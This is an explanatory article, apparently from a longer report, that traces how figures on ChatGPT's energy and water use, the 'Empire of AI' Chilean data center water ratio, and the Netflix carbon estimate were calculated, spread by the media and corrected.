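To find out how far the claim had spread, Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and examined 100 articles published by April 11, 2025. They sorted the articles by what they told readers about energy:

| What the article gave | Share |
|---|---|
| 3 Wh per query, or ten times a Google search | 53% |
| Another precise figure for ChatGPT queries | 22% |
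| Only global figures for data centers | 11% |
| Other topics, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek | 8% |
| An explicit call for transparency or caution | 5% |

Luccioni and colleagues think the articles in the second row probably also started from 3 Wh and converted it into comparisons with the electricity used by light bulbs or American households. They add the first two rows and report that 75% of articles gave an estimate without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source.

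The results describe what someone would have found by typing that phrase into Google News, where Google's ranking determined which articles came up. Articles about AI that never discuss ChatGPT's energy use would not appear, so the 53% is not a share of all AI coverage. One of the paper's four authors did the analysis, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone else checked the sorting, which languages the analysis included or how far back the articles went.

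The 75% is exactly the sum of 53% and 22%, which implies that no article with a number also gave a source or a caveat. That is hard to reconcile with stories such as those from dpa and public radio, which named Goldman Sachs. Luccioni and colleagues may have counted only original sources. It is safer to conclude that most of the articles gave a precise number and very few warned readers about it.

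### Epoch AI's recalculation

Two months before that cut-off date, Epoch AI had published a much lower estimate. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* arrives at about 0.3 Wh for a typical question to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Like SemiAnalysis, Epoch AI had no access to OpenAI's servers and had to work from assumptions, but it explained each one:

1. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size. Epoch AI's best guess was 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. To err on the high side it used 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter of them are active at a time, which makes 100 billion.
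2. Each active parameter needs about two arithmetic operations per token. An answer of 500 tokens, or roughly 400 words, therefore takes 100 trillion operations.
3. An Nvidia H100, the chip Epoch AI assumed, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the answer would take 0.1 seconds of its time. Chips answering queries run far below full speed. At 10% of it, the answer takes one second.
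4. With its share of the server and the building, each chip can draw up to 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed an average of 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.
5. One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 watt-seconds. Dividing by 3,600 gives 0.29 Wh.

The 10% in the third step is the roughest input. Epoch AI supported it with the prices companies charge to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone can download. If the chips ran at full speed, a million tokens would cost about 22 cents to produce, but the average price was $3.50, or 16 times as much. If the price only covered costs, this would imply about 6% and raise the estimate to 0.46 Wh. Any profit in the price would lower the estimate. Epoch AI acknowledged that other reasonable assumptions could lead to anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh, which includes the old figure.

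Most of the difference from the 2023 estimate comes from the length of the answer:

| Assumption | SemiAnalysis and de Vries | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per answer | 2,000 | 500 |
| Chip | Nvidia A100 | Nvidia H100 |
| Average power per chip | About 810 watts | 1,050 watts |
| Energy per answer | 2.9 Wh | 0.3 Wh |

The shorter answer lowers the estimate by a factor of four and the smaller model by another 1.75, for a combined factor of seven. Newer chips and other differences account for the rest of the tenfold gap between the two estimates. Epoch AI had evidence for shorter answers from a large collection of chatbot conversations, which averaged under 270 tokens per response. Changing only the answer length in de Vries's calculation gives about 0.7 Wh. So 3 Wh was probably too high even for early 2023, though by less than a factor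 of ten.

De Vries also drew support from a measurement of BLOOM, an openly available model about as large as GPT-3, which used 914 kWh to answer 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. Epoch AI objects that BLOOM ran as a research project with few users and handled requests one at a time. Commercial services process many requests together, which spreads the energy over more answers.

Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh applies to short questions. When a user pastes in a long text, the model has to relate every token to every other, so the work grows roughly with the square of the length. Epoch AI estimates about 2.5 Wh for an input of 10,000 tokens, comparable to a long magazine article, and almost 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens, or about 200 pages. The model does this work once per document, not for each follow-up question. Better algorithms could reduce the work, but Epoch AI did not know whether OpenAI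 used them. Without them, asking ChatGPT to summarize a long article could have used nearly as much energy as the old claim gave for any question.

Some coverage of the new estimate repeated the old mistake. PC Gamer reported in its headline that ChatGPT now used "about the same as Google search". That is true only if a search still uses 0.3 Wh, the figure Google gave in 2009. Epoch AI had declined to estimate what a search uses today. It could be less, because chips and data centers have improved, or more, because Google has added AI-written summaries to its results. Luccioni and colleagues also point out that search engines now run on the same broad type of model as chatbots. Nobody outside Google can calculate the ratio without a current figure from the company.

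### Estimates in 2026

Later work supports the lower figure for ordinary text queries. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft modeled large commercial services and found a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. They conclude that prominent public estimates had been 4 to 20 times too high. The study appeared in Joule, which had also published de Vries's commentary. Microsoft sells AI services and supplies OpenAI with computing power, so it benefits from low estimates, but Epoch AI independently reached nearly the same number. The figures OpenAI and Google have published for their own chatbots are also close to 0.3 Wh.

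Ritchie, drawing on the IEA's 2026 report, puts text queries at 0.1 to 0.6 Wh, depending on length. In the same benchmarks, agents and reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, use several to tens of watt-hours. The IEA's agent test involves only four to six rounds of calls and responses. Ritchie assumes 100 Wh for each of a heavy user's agent tasks, including cooling and other overhead. Twenty-four such tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, about 7% of daily US electricity use per person.

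Even a small proportion of demanding queries raises the average. *Energy Use per AI Inference Task* (Laurent, 2026) gives the Microsoft study's estimate for long reasoning queries as 3.91 Wh. If one query in ten uses that much and the rest use 0.31 Wh, the average is 0.67 Wh, more than double the figure for ordinary text. Oviedo and colleagues make the same point about total energy use. They also expect better models, software and chips to cut consumption by a factor of 8 to 20.

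The IEA has moved away from the comparison with Google. According to *From myth to metrics*, neither of its two main 2025 reports, *Electricity 2025* and *Energy and AI*, used the tenfold ratio. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the second report, bases its forecast on servers, and projects that electricity use will grow 30% a year in servers with AI chips and 9% in conventional ones. In 2026 the agency instead compared the energy used for simple text with that used by agents. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) notes that today's data centers use enough electricity to generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year.

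The IEA's illustrative figure for the electricity used if chatbot queries replaced searches has also fallen, from almost 10 TWh a year in 2024 to the 3.65 TWh that Ritchie takes from the 2026 report.

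## How "a bottle per 10 to 50 answers" became "a bottle per email"

The claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write one email comes from a graphic The Washington Post published in September 2024. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, supplied the numbers. Ren had co-written the 2023 paper that estimated a bottle for every 10 to 50 GPT-3 answers. The new estimate was about 30 times higher per answer, almost entirely because Ren assumed that GPT-4 used far more electricity.

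In the first version of the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT used 500 mL of water for a conversation of "roughly 20-50 questions and answers", rather than 10 to 50. They assumed 3.96 Wh per answer, a PUE of 1.2, 1.8 liters of water per kWh at the power plant, and 0.5 to 5 liters per kWh on site, depending on the weather. Those inputs give 10.5 to 28 mL per answer, or 18 to 47 answers per bottle. The 1.8 liters excluded evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. For a later version, the team switched to a source that includes it, and counting evaporation from Washington State's dams lowered the bottom of the range to about 10 answers per bottle.

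Early coverage included the estimate's conditions. In *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, Syed interviewed Ren for the news site The Markup in April 2023. Ren gave a range of 20 to 50 questions and answers per bottle and said it depended on when and where the model ran. The estimate also left out the water used to make the servers and chips, and Ren's "gut feeling" was that including it would raise the total at least tenfold.

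In the same first version, Li and colleagues expected GPT-4 to use several times as much water as GPT-3, but wrote that there was too little public data for a reasonable estimate. Seventeen months later, Ren gave the Post an estimate for GPT-4.

### The Washington Post's graphic

Pranshu Verma and Shelly Tan, who made the graphic, reported that a 100-word email written with GPT-4 took 519 mL of water and 140 Wh of electricity at an average US data center. They also estimated that if one in ten working Americans asked for one email a week, the emails would take 435 million liters of water and 121,517 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, and Futurism repeated those totals.

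Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, compared these inputs with the ones for GPT-3. Energy per answer had risen from 4 to 140 Wh, a factor of 35, while water had risen from 16.9 to 519 mL, a factor of 31. The two factors would match if the 140 Wh already included the electricity for cooling, which the 4 Wh did not. With the US averages from the 2023 paper, the alternatives are:

- 140 Wh for the servers alone: 0.14 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.592 liters
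- 140 Wh for servers and cooling together: (0.14 ÷ 1.17) × 0.55 + 0.14 × 3.142 = 0.506 liters

The result for servers and cooling together matches 519 mL to within rounding, since 144 Wh would give exactly 519. If Ren calculated it this way, the water used per kWh was the same in both estimates, and the whole increase came from the higher energy figure. About 87% of the bottle would again be water used at power plants, leaving less than 70 mL for the data center.

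The email was also shorter than the GPT-3 exchange, so the increase per word was larger still.

### Testing 140 Wh

The simplest way to test the 140 Wh figure is to compare it with the server's power. Masley notes that GPT-4 ran on servers drawing about 10 kW. At that power, a 100-word email would use 140 Wh if it occupied the whole server for 50 seconds. But commercial servers answer many requests at once. Haverford College, whose computer science department runs a tracker of AI's environmental impact, assumes 64 at a time. With 64 requests sharing the server, an email would have to take about 54 minutes to write to use 140 Wh.

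An early rebuttal, *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025), checked the figure of 140 Wh per email against OpenAI's prices. OpenAI charged software developers $5 or $10 per million tokens from GPT-4o, so an email of about 120 tokens cost them 0.06 to 0.12 cents. At 6 cents per kWh, 140 Wh of electricity costs 0.84 cents. If the figure were right, OpenAI would have been paying 7 to 14 times as much for electricity as it charged for the email, not counting the cost of chips.

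The Post's figure was for GPT-4, an older and more expensive model than GPT-4o, but this hardly changes the result. According to hauntsaninja, the price of GPT-4-quality text had fallen by a factor of six since GPT-4's launch, so the same email would have cost about 0.72 cents at the launch price, still less than the supposed cost of the electricity.

Prices also give a rough estimate of the email's electricity use. If electricity made up 8% of OpenAI's prices, as SemiAnalysis's cost model implies, and cost 10 cents per kWh, the email would have used about 6 Wh at GPT-4's launch price and 1 Wh at GPT-4o's. Nobody outside OpenAI knows its profit margin, and it may have sold some answers at a loss, but the estimate is very unlikely to be so far off that the email used 140 Wh.

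The rebuttal's own conclusion, that the Post was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, is less secure. It has two steps:

1. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives 4 Wh for a page of text. If a page has 500 words, 100 words take 0.8 Wh, and 140 Wh is 175 times as much.
2. Prices have since fallen by a factor of six, which hauntsaninja treats as a minimum for the gain in efficiency. Multiplying 175 by six gives 1,050.

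Companies can cut prices for reasons other than efficiency, such as competition. The first step also uses GPT-3's energy as the baseline for GPT-4 because OpenAI launched both at the same price. The author has worked at OpenAI since 2020 and so had an interest in a low figure, but used only public information and acknowledged that OpenAI's failure to publish official numbers didn't help.

### Where the 140 Wh came from

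Neither the Post's article nor the paper it cited for the method explained the 140 Wh. In May 2026 Masley tried to reconstruct it, mainly from what Ren had said on the podcast *Policy for the Planet*:

1. Ren said that GPT-4 was commonly believed to have 1.8 trillion parameters, and that estimating its energy use meant interpolating from small open models.
2. On that basis, Ren said, writing two emails with GPT-4 could take enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. Masley puts a mile at about 273 Wh, which makes 137 Wh per email.
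3. Ren also talked about writing emails of 100 to 200 words with Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. A later paper by Ren's team gave 17 Wh for 500 words from that model, so a 150-word email would take 5.1 Wh.
4. GPT-4 would have about 26 times as many parameters as the Llama model. Multiplying 5.1 Wh by 26 gives 133 Wh, close to the Post's 140.

Masley argues that this calculation would contain four errors:

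| Suspected error | Overestimate |
|---|---|
| Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters, though a 2023 leak suggested that GPT-4 used only about 280 billion for each token | 6 times |
| Assuming that energy rises in proportion to the length of Llama's answers | 1.5 times |
| Starting from laboratory tests, which are less efficient than a commercial service | 4 to 20 times |
| Applying an estimate for about 150 words to a 100-word email | 1.5 times |

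Together they make a factor of 54 to 270, which Masley rounds to 50 to 250. Dividing 140 Wh by the unrounded factor gives 0.5 to 2.6 Wh.

The reconstruction is a plausible guess, but its details don't fully fit together. Masley has to assume 150-word emails to reach 133 Wh for GPT-4, but 200-word emails to match Ren's statement that two emails from the Llama model would fully charge an iPhone 16 Pro. At 200 words, the GPT-4 figure would be about 175 Wh. Masley also writes that Ren's team took the worst hardware arrangement from a set of Microsoft tests, but the reconstruction starts from the most efficient one. The factor of 4 to 20 describes research estimates in general and may overlap with the other errors. Masley accepts that the four errors are not fully independent.

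Ren gave a different account in an email quoted in Sentient Media's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use* in August 2026, attributing the energy value to EcoLogits "as of mid 2024" and the water rates to technology companies' disclosures. EcoLogits, a free tool maintained by the nonprofit GenAI Impact, estimates the impacts of AI models. It covers the servers and the data center's cooling but not training, network traffic or the user's device (Rincé and Banse, 2025, *EcoLogits*).

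Some older evidence supports Ren's account. Around January 2025, more than a year before Masley's reconstruction, Li and colleagues updated their paper and cited the EcoLogits calculator for the statement that GPT-4 could use substantially more energy than GPT-3. The calculator still listed its water estimate as "upcoming" in April 2025, so Ren would have needed another source for the water rates.

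The two accounts may describe much the same calculation. RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models* explains that the developers measured open models, found that energy per token rose linearly with the number of parameters, and relied partly on leaks to extend the method to closed models. Ren's podcast description of interpolating from small open models would fit that method. But if the number came from EcoLogits, Masley's chain of inputs may not explain the error, and the correction factors that depend on it may not apply. Sentient Media doesn't give the settings Ren used in the calculator, so readers cannot repeat the calculation.

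EcoLogits produced some very high figures at the time. In a discussion on its GitHub page, the user cleophass pointed out that the calculator gave up to 35.1 Wh for a GPT-4o answer of about 300 tokens. A 2025 benchmark study had put GPT-4o at 0.42 Wh for short prompts and 1.79 Wh for long ones, so the calculator's top figure was about 20 to 84 times as high. A maintainer replied that the method "might overshoot energy consumption", mostly because its benchmark was far from large-scale commercial use, and that the team planned to revise the method that summer.

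Haverford's tracker uses a formula from the revised method. The formula has separate terms for the number of requests handled together and the number of parameters active at one time, assumed to be 300 billion for GPT. Both terms relate to weaknesses that Masley had identified in the 140 Wh figure, whether or not Ren calculated it the way Masley supposed.

### Ren's revised estimate

Ren told Sentient Media that the 2024 estimate "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". After exchanging emails with Masley in May 2026, Ren estimated that a typical answer uses about 15 mL of water, roughly 5 mL of it at the data center.

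Some people have overstated this concession. *Every ChatGPT conversation drinks a bottle of water*, an article by Submer, a company that sells data center cooling, reports the 15 mL figure but adds that Ren indicated the old estimate was "likely far too high". Ren is quoted as saying that the estimate is out of date and depended on assumptions. Ren also told Sentient Media that it was the best possible estimate with the information available in 2024.

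The estimates now look like this:

| Estimate | What it describes | Water per answer | Answers per 500 mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, first version, 2023 | GPT-3 exchange | 10.5 to 28 mL | 18 to 47 |
| Li and colleagues, later version | GPT-3 exchange, US average | 16.9 mL | 30 |
| Ren for The Washington Post, 2024 | 100-word email with GPT-4 | 519 mL | Just under 1 |
| Ren, 2026 | Typical chatbot answer | About 15 mL | 33 |
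| EcoLogits, 2026, cited by Sentient Media | Email with ChatGPT 5.5 | 6.11 mL | 82 |

Ren's new figure of 15 mL is almost the same as the old US average for GPT-3, but more than ten times the 1.3 mL that the paper's formula gives for an answer using 0.3 Wh. Cooling explains part of the difference. About a third of the 15 mL is used on site, compared with 13% in the GPT-3 estimate, which suggests that Ren now assumes more water per kWh at the data center. But most of the difference must come from energy. At the earlier rate for power plants, the 10 mL used off site corresponds to about 2.7 Wh per answer.

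Ren has given two reasons for the fall since 2024, one of which is efficiency. Knowable Magazine's *How much of a problem is AI's water use* reports Ren's view that the estimate is outdated because AI models have become more efficient. Ren also told Sentient Media that the fall was broadly consistent with Google's report of a 33-fold gain in energy efficiency for a typical Gemini text request between May 2024 and May 2025. Dividing 500 mL by 33 gives 15.2 mL, so Ren may have reached the new figure by applying Google's gain to the old one. If so, any error in the 2024 figure would have carried over into the new one.

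The other reason is better information. Ren attributed EcoLogits's lower current figure to "methodological changes and newer data sources", which affect the estimate but not how much water a chatbot uses.

Better information probably accounts for more of the change. Later efficiency gains cannot explain why 140 Wh fails the server and price tests, since both use the hardware and prices of 2023 and 2024. If the price-based estimate of 1 to 6 Wh is right, the Post's figure was already roughly 25 to 150 times too high. That would leave a factor of 3 to 20 for real improvement to reach today's 0.3 Wh for an ordinary question. In Masley's reconstruction, error accounts for even more of the change. Calling the figure merely outdated is therefore too generous, particularly as OpenAI's prices were public when the Post ran the graphic.

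Ren's wider concern about AI's water use doesn't depend on the bottle-per-email figure. Li and colleagues expect the water used per request to fall but the total to keep rising, as people use AI more and for larger tasks. In *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (2026), a set of slides for Vermont legislators, Ren stressed that cooling water comes mainly from public water systems, and Ren's recent work deals with peak demand on those systems. The slides also had a section on the benefits of water cooling, which in many places is the most efficient way to cool a data center.

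### From one email to every question

The Post's article appeared on September 18, 2024. The next day, TechRepublic published *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, which treated the email as a small task and said that water use "only increases from there". A Tom's Hardware headline that same day gave a higher figure, "up to 3 bottles of water" for 100 words. The three-bottle figure was presumably for Washington State, where the formula gives about 1.4 liters at 140 Wh. Nearly all of that is evaporation from reservoirs. Masley calculates that leaving it out would cut the state's GPT-3 figure from 47.5 mL to about 5.5 mL.

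Several outlets reported that the whole bottle was used in the data center. Masley acknowledges that the Post made clear that much of the water was used elsewhere, but many people saw only the graphic. FlowingData's *Energy used to generate an email with AI* (2024) passed it on with the explanation that the bottle was "for cooling data centers". Fresh Water News' *A bottle of water per email* also said the water was used to cool chatbot servers, as did *AI's environmental cost includes massive water and power usage*, a summary on the environmental news site EHN. On the figures Ren appears to have used, cooling accounted for about an eighth of the bottle, so these summaries would have overstated the data center's own water use even if the 519 mL had been right.

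Fortune added an error in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT* (Thier, 2025), which applied the Post's annual total to "one in 10 U.S. residents—16 million people". The Post's calculation was for working Americans, and a tenth of all residents would be about twice as many people. Fortune first ran the story in September 2024 and republished it during the Los Angeles fires the following January, three days after hauntsaninja's rebuttal. The article also quoted Ren, who wrote that AI had not yet "tangibly taken away our most essential natural water resources", a more measured view than the headline's.

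Masley lists places that repeated the claim, including the fact-checking site Snopes, in *AI's Impact on the Environment, Explained*, published on January 16, 2025. Others on the list are the British magazine Engineering & Technology, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute in Washington and, in February 2026, Newsweek and Katie Couric Media. Sentient Media adds The Guardian and Forbes. A handout from Indiana University repeated both numbers and converted the 140 Wh into seven full charges of an iPhone Pro Max. Masley thinks social media did even more to spread the claim, through hundreds of popular videos and images.

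As people repeated the claim, they often dropped the email too. *The 500 mL Myth*, part of a wiki about AI and water, gives the usual version as a bottle for every question put to ChatGPT. The Post had described one task, one length of answer and one model. The 2023 wording may have added to the confusion, because readers can easily take a bottle per "conversation" to mean a bottle per message if they aren't told that the conversation includes 20 to 50 questions.

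Corrections have been rare. Fortune's page still gave 519 mL in May 2026, with no correction notice. EHN's summary was unchanged in December 2025, as was the Fresh Water News item in February 2026. Neither Masley nor Sentient Media mentions a correction by the Post, although both traced the figure to the Post's article.

Ren's revision did not stop the claim either. In June 2026, about two weeks after the emails with Masley, the technology site BGR ran *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water* (Fadilpasic, 2026), which said data centers used an "incredible amount of water" to cool their servers. Five days later, Space Daily published *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026). It was more careful than most, calling the bottle an estimate and including electricity generation as well as cooling, but it still applied the figure to an email written with "ChatGPT"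 rather than with a model from 2023.

By then the rebuttal had also begun to reach general readers. In July 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published an interview by Bateman and Masley (2026), *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*, whose subheading questioned the bottle statistic. KEYT, a local television station's website, republished Sentient Media's article. Sentient Media had taken up the subject to argue that people who want to save water should eat less meat, citing the small water footprint of a chatbot answer.

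In September 2026, *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* equated a 500 mL bottle with 10 to 50 medium-length "AI responses", without mentioning that Li and colleagues had calculated the original range for GPT-3, a model released in 2020.

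## Unit errors: the Chilean data center in "Empire of AI" and the Netflix estimate

In *Empire of AI*, a bestselling book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao (2025) wrote that a data center Google wanted to build near Santiago, Chile, could use "more than one thousand times" as much water as the roughly 88,000 residents of Cerrillos, the surrounding municipality. The correct ratio was 1.045. Hao had read the residents' water use as liters when it was in cubic meters. This error was much larger than the one in the bottle-per-email figure, but it was easier to find because Hao had put the whole calculation in an endnote, while critics of the email figure had to guess how Ren had arrived at 140 Wh.

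### The sum in the endnote

Google had told the Chilean authorities that the data center could use 169 liters a second. Hao turned this into a yearly volume and divided it by what the residents had supposedly used in 2019:

- 169 liters × 31,536,000 seconds = 5,329,584,000 liters a year
- 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 = 1,045

About six months after the book came out, Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, divided the residents' total water use by the number of residents. The result was 0.16 liters per person per day, but an adult needs to drink at least two. Masley guessed that the local utility had reported the total in cubic meters (1,000 liters each). In that case, each resident would have used 159 liters a day, close to the 180 he gives as the Chilean average.

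He also found a document from the utility showing that it sold 54,148,639 cubic meters of water in 2019 in an area of about 650,000 people that includes Cerrillos. Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of the demand, or 5.4 million cubic meters. The book gives almost the same number but in a different unit.

In the comments where Hao and Masley discussed the figure, a reader noticed another clue in the same chapter. Hao wrote that a data center Google planned in Uruguay would use two million gallons of water a day, as much as 55,000 people. The maximum for Cerrillos, just under four million gallons a day, should then have been enough for about twice as many people, but the book's ratio implied some 90 million, several times the population of Chile.

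### Hao's reply and the correction

Hao replied under Masley's post in mid-November 2025 that the number came from a freedom-of-information request to SMAPA, the municipal water utility that serves Cerrillos and neighboring Maipú. She had thought the number strange before publication and had asked a Chilean journalist working with her to check whether the utility meant cubic meters. The utility never answered. The two then consulted Chilean journalists and organizations that had followed the dispute over the data center. They corroborated the number, so Hao kept it.

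These local sources may have been repeating the same mistake. Before the book came out, the environmental activist Vallejos Calderón wrote in *Los costos de estar conectados* that the data center at full capacity would use a year's worth of Cerrillos's household water in 24 hours. At 169 liters a second, the data center would use 14.6 million liters a day. If that were a year's supply for 80,000 people, each would have half a liter a day. By the correct figures, the data center would take 349 days to use a year's worth of the household water.

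Hao also posted the text of the utility's answer, which allows another check of the unit. It listed 2019 water use as 35.3 million for Maipú's residents and 5.1 million for Cerrillos's. If these figures were in liters, together they would be less than a thousandth of all the water the utility sold. In cubic meters they are three-quarters of it, which is reasonable because the total also includes businesses and part of a third municipality.

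Masley pointed out that the table in the utility's reply had no units. In the text Hao posted, the word "liters" appears only in the original request, which the utility had copied into its reply. But Hao says the document labels its figures "litros de agua" (liters of water), and she published an image of it. Either way, she got the wrong unit from an official document, though the number was obviously impossible.

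Hao said her collaborator would ask the utility again, in person if it kept ignoring emails. Later that month, she posted a Twitter thread acknowledging a substantial error and thanking Masley, as WIRED reported. On December 17, after she and her collaborator confirmed the mistake, she published a correction. In the corrected sentence, the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". Hao took full responsibility and accepted that checking whether the document's numbers made sense would have prevented the error. She also changed "consume" to "use" in a passage on AI's worldwide water demand. The next day, Masley added a note to his post commending her.

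### Maximum use and likely use

The correction did not settle Masley's other objection, that 169 liters per second was a maximum, which Hao had multiplied by every second of the year. Masley argues that companies apply for enough water to cover the hottest days with every server busy, and that they request a generous amount because getting a bigger permit later is harder. He compared the project with Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, which had permission to draw about the same amount per day but used 275 million gallons in a year, about 20% of the maximum. He therefore expected the Chilean site to use around 1 million gallons a day, which he estimated was 0.22 times the residents' consumption.

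| Calculation | Data center, liters a year | Residents, liters a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's book | 5.33 billion | 5.1 million | 1,045 |
| Hao's correction | 5.33 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.045 |
| Masley's 1 million gallons a day | 1.38 billion | 5.1 billion | 0.27 |
| Same use as The Dalles | 1.04 billion | 5.1 billion | 0.20 |

Masley's figure of 0.22 is not in the table because it depends on a conversion error. He converts 1 million gallons a day to 1.767 billion liters a year, but the correct figure is 1.38 billion. He treats the result as 3% of the utility's sales, equates that share with 19,500 of the 650,000 people it serves, and seems to have divided 19,500 by the 88,000 residents of Cerrillos. The error makes little difference, since a direct calculation gives between 0.20 and 0.27.

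Hao gives two reasons for keeping the maximum. Researchers have not agreed on how much to deduct from it, so any particular discount for an unbuilt data center would be speculation. Companies can also ask for more water later. Amazon did so in Aragon, Spain, where it requested 48% more for three existing data centers, citing rising temperatures.

One site in Oregon is weak evidence for a site in Chile. Google's existing data center in Quilicura, on the other side of Santiago, is a closer comparison, though the source is weaker. It has rights to 50 liters of water a second. Gadget Review's *Chile’s AI Data Centers Are Draining Ancient Wetlands Dry* puts its consumption at 461 million liters in 2024, or 29% of what those rights would allow. If the Cerrillos data center used the same share of its maximum, it would consume 0.31 times as much water as the residents.

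Leaving out the discount is also an assumption, and a less likely one, because it assumes the pumps run at full rate day and night, even in winter. Amazon's request suggests that a data center can come close to its limit, but not that it draws the maximum all year. A careful reader can tell from the words "could use" that the figure is an upper bound, but those words are easy to drop when repeating the figure. In a Tech Policy Press interview that Masley quotes, Hao herself said that Google was "proposing" to consume more than a thousand times as much water as the residents did.

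The appropriate number depends on its purpose. A regulator has to know whether the water source could sustain the maximum use, and the Santiago environmental court that later reviewed the project, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), required an assessment of the worst case. An estimate of likely use, even a rough one, is needed to know how much water the data center would have taken in an ordinary year.

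"Off by 1,000" and "off by 4,500" describe different comparisons. The unit error is a factor of 1,000, found by comparing the book's ratio with the same ratio in the right units. Hao and Masley agree on this arithmetic. Masley gets 4,500 by dividing 1,000 by 0.22, so he is comparing what the book gave as a maximum with what he thinks Google would normally have used. The size of the unit error doesn't depend on how one interprets the Oregon case.

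### Wells, not taps

Hao and Masley both describe 169 liters a second as the most that Google would have been permitted to draw, but its water rights were for 228 liters a second, of which it proposed to use 169, according to *ORD. N° 158* (Ríos, 2020), a letter from the regional director of Chile's water authority. The court calls the 169 liters the "maximum flow" in the company's 30-year model of the effect on groundwater.

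The court's ruling also contradicts the book on the source of the water. Hao wrote that Google would take drinking water directly from Cerrillos's public supply, and the calculation in the correction still refers to potable water. According to the ruling, the data center would have pumped raw groundwater from three wells on its own site. Masley's estimate that it would have added 3% to the utility's demand has the same problem, since the utility would not have supplied the water. Residents' consumption is still useful for judging the scale of the data center's water use, but the local dispute was about the aquifer.

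Google's own model predicted that well water levels would fall by 60 cm. On January 31, 2020, the water authority said it could not rule out that this was a significant impact. It also said Google had not provided the information needed to avoid a full environmental study. The environmental assessment service asked the authority to clarify. A week later, in Ríos's letter, the authority reasoned that the project would make no difference because the previous holders of the water rights had apparently been pumping the same water elsewhere in the aquifer. It still called Google's information deficient. Regulators approved the data center on February 24.

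### What became of the project

In February 2022 Google proposed replacing the water-cooled towers with air-cooled equipment, which would have ended its use of groundwater. An activist told TIME that the company had agreed to this after several meetings with residents. The municipality and 13 of the 14 residents who had challenged the approval then withdrew, according to Climate Case Chart, a database of climate lawsuits.

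The remaining resident continued the case, and the court still examined the original plan because the new cooling system had not changed the approval. On February 26, 2024, it partly annulled that approval. It found the water authority's reasoning contradictory and ordered a new assessment that accounts for the effects of climate change on the aquifer. In its coverage of the ruling, Semafor wrote that the data center would use 7.6 million liters a day, about half the daily total at 169 liters a second. Semafor's figure equals the two million gallons that Hao gives for Google's project in Uruguay, so it may have confused the two projects.

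Google halted the project that September and told the Associated Press that a new process would "start from scratch" at the same location (*Google to pause plans for big data center in Chile*, 2024). The new plans used air cooling, as heise online's *Potential environmental impact* reported. In late 2025, Hao and Masley were therefore arguing about the likely water use of a design that Google had moved away from more than three years earlier.

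The corrected ratio would still have been newsworthy when Google applied. WIRED called a request for more than 100% of what a city's residents use "still nothing to sneeze at", particularly in a long drought. Even at a fifth or a third of that amount, the data center would have been a very large user of an aquifer where the authorities had already stopped granting new water rights.

### Half an hour of Netflix

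A confusion between bits and bytes caused a similar error in 2019. The Shift Project, a French think tank, published a report that July on the climate impact of online video. In October, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked one of its staff how much carbon dioxide half an hour of viewing emits. The staff member said 1.6 kg, as much as driving 3.9 miles.

Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) later explained on the think tank's behalf, in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?*, that the staff member had worked out the estimate on the spot from a spreadsheet. The model behind the spreadsheet assumed that video streams at 3 megabits per second, but the spreadsheet used 3 megabytes per second. A byte is eight bits, so an hour of video came to 10.8 gigabytes instead of 1.35, and the carbon estimate was eight times too high.

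Some outlets also presented the claim as being about Netflix, though The Shift Project had meant an average for all online video. France 24, for example, ran AFP's story under a headline about "your Netflix habit". The New York Post, CBC, Yahoo, Deutsche Welle and Gizmodo were among the outlets that repeated the claim.

George Kamiya, an analyst at the IEA, recalculated the figure for the climate news site Carbon Brief in February 2020 and found that it was 30 to 60 times too high. He noticed that the original seemed to assume 24 megabits per second, exactly eight times the 3 megabits per second that The Shift Project had stated. The Shift Project (2020) published its correction on June 15. Kamiya lowered his own estimate that December in an update to the IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020).

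| Estimate | Carbon dioxide per half hour |
|---|---|
| The Shift Project, October 2019 | 1.6 kg |
| Kamiya, February 2020 | 0.041 kg |
| The Shift Project, corrected June 2020 | 0.2 kg |
| Kamiya, updated December 2020 | 0.018 kg |

By Kamiya's later estimate, half an hour of Netflix was equivalent to driving about 100 meters.

As with Cerrillos, a simple check would have exposed the error in the original number. It implied that streaming uses 6.1 kWh an hour, about as much power as six electric heaters. According to Kamiya, Netflix had 167 million subscribers who watched two hours a day. At 6.1 kWh an hour, they would have used about 740 TWh a year, more than the roughly 450 TWh used by all the world's data centers and data networks combined.

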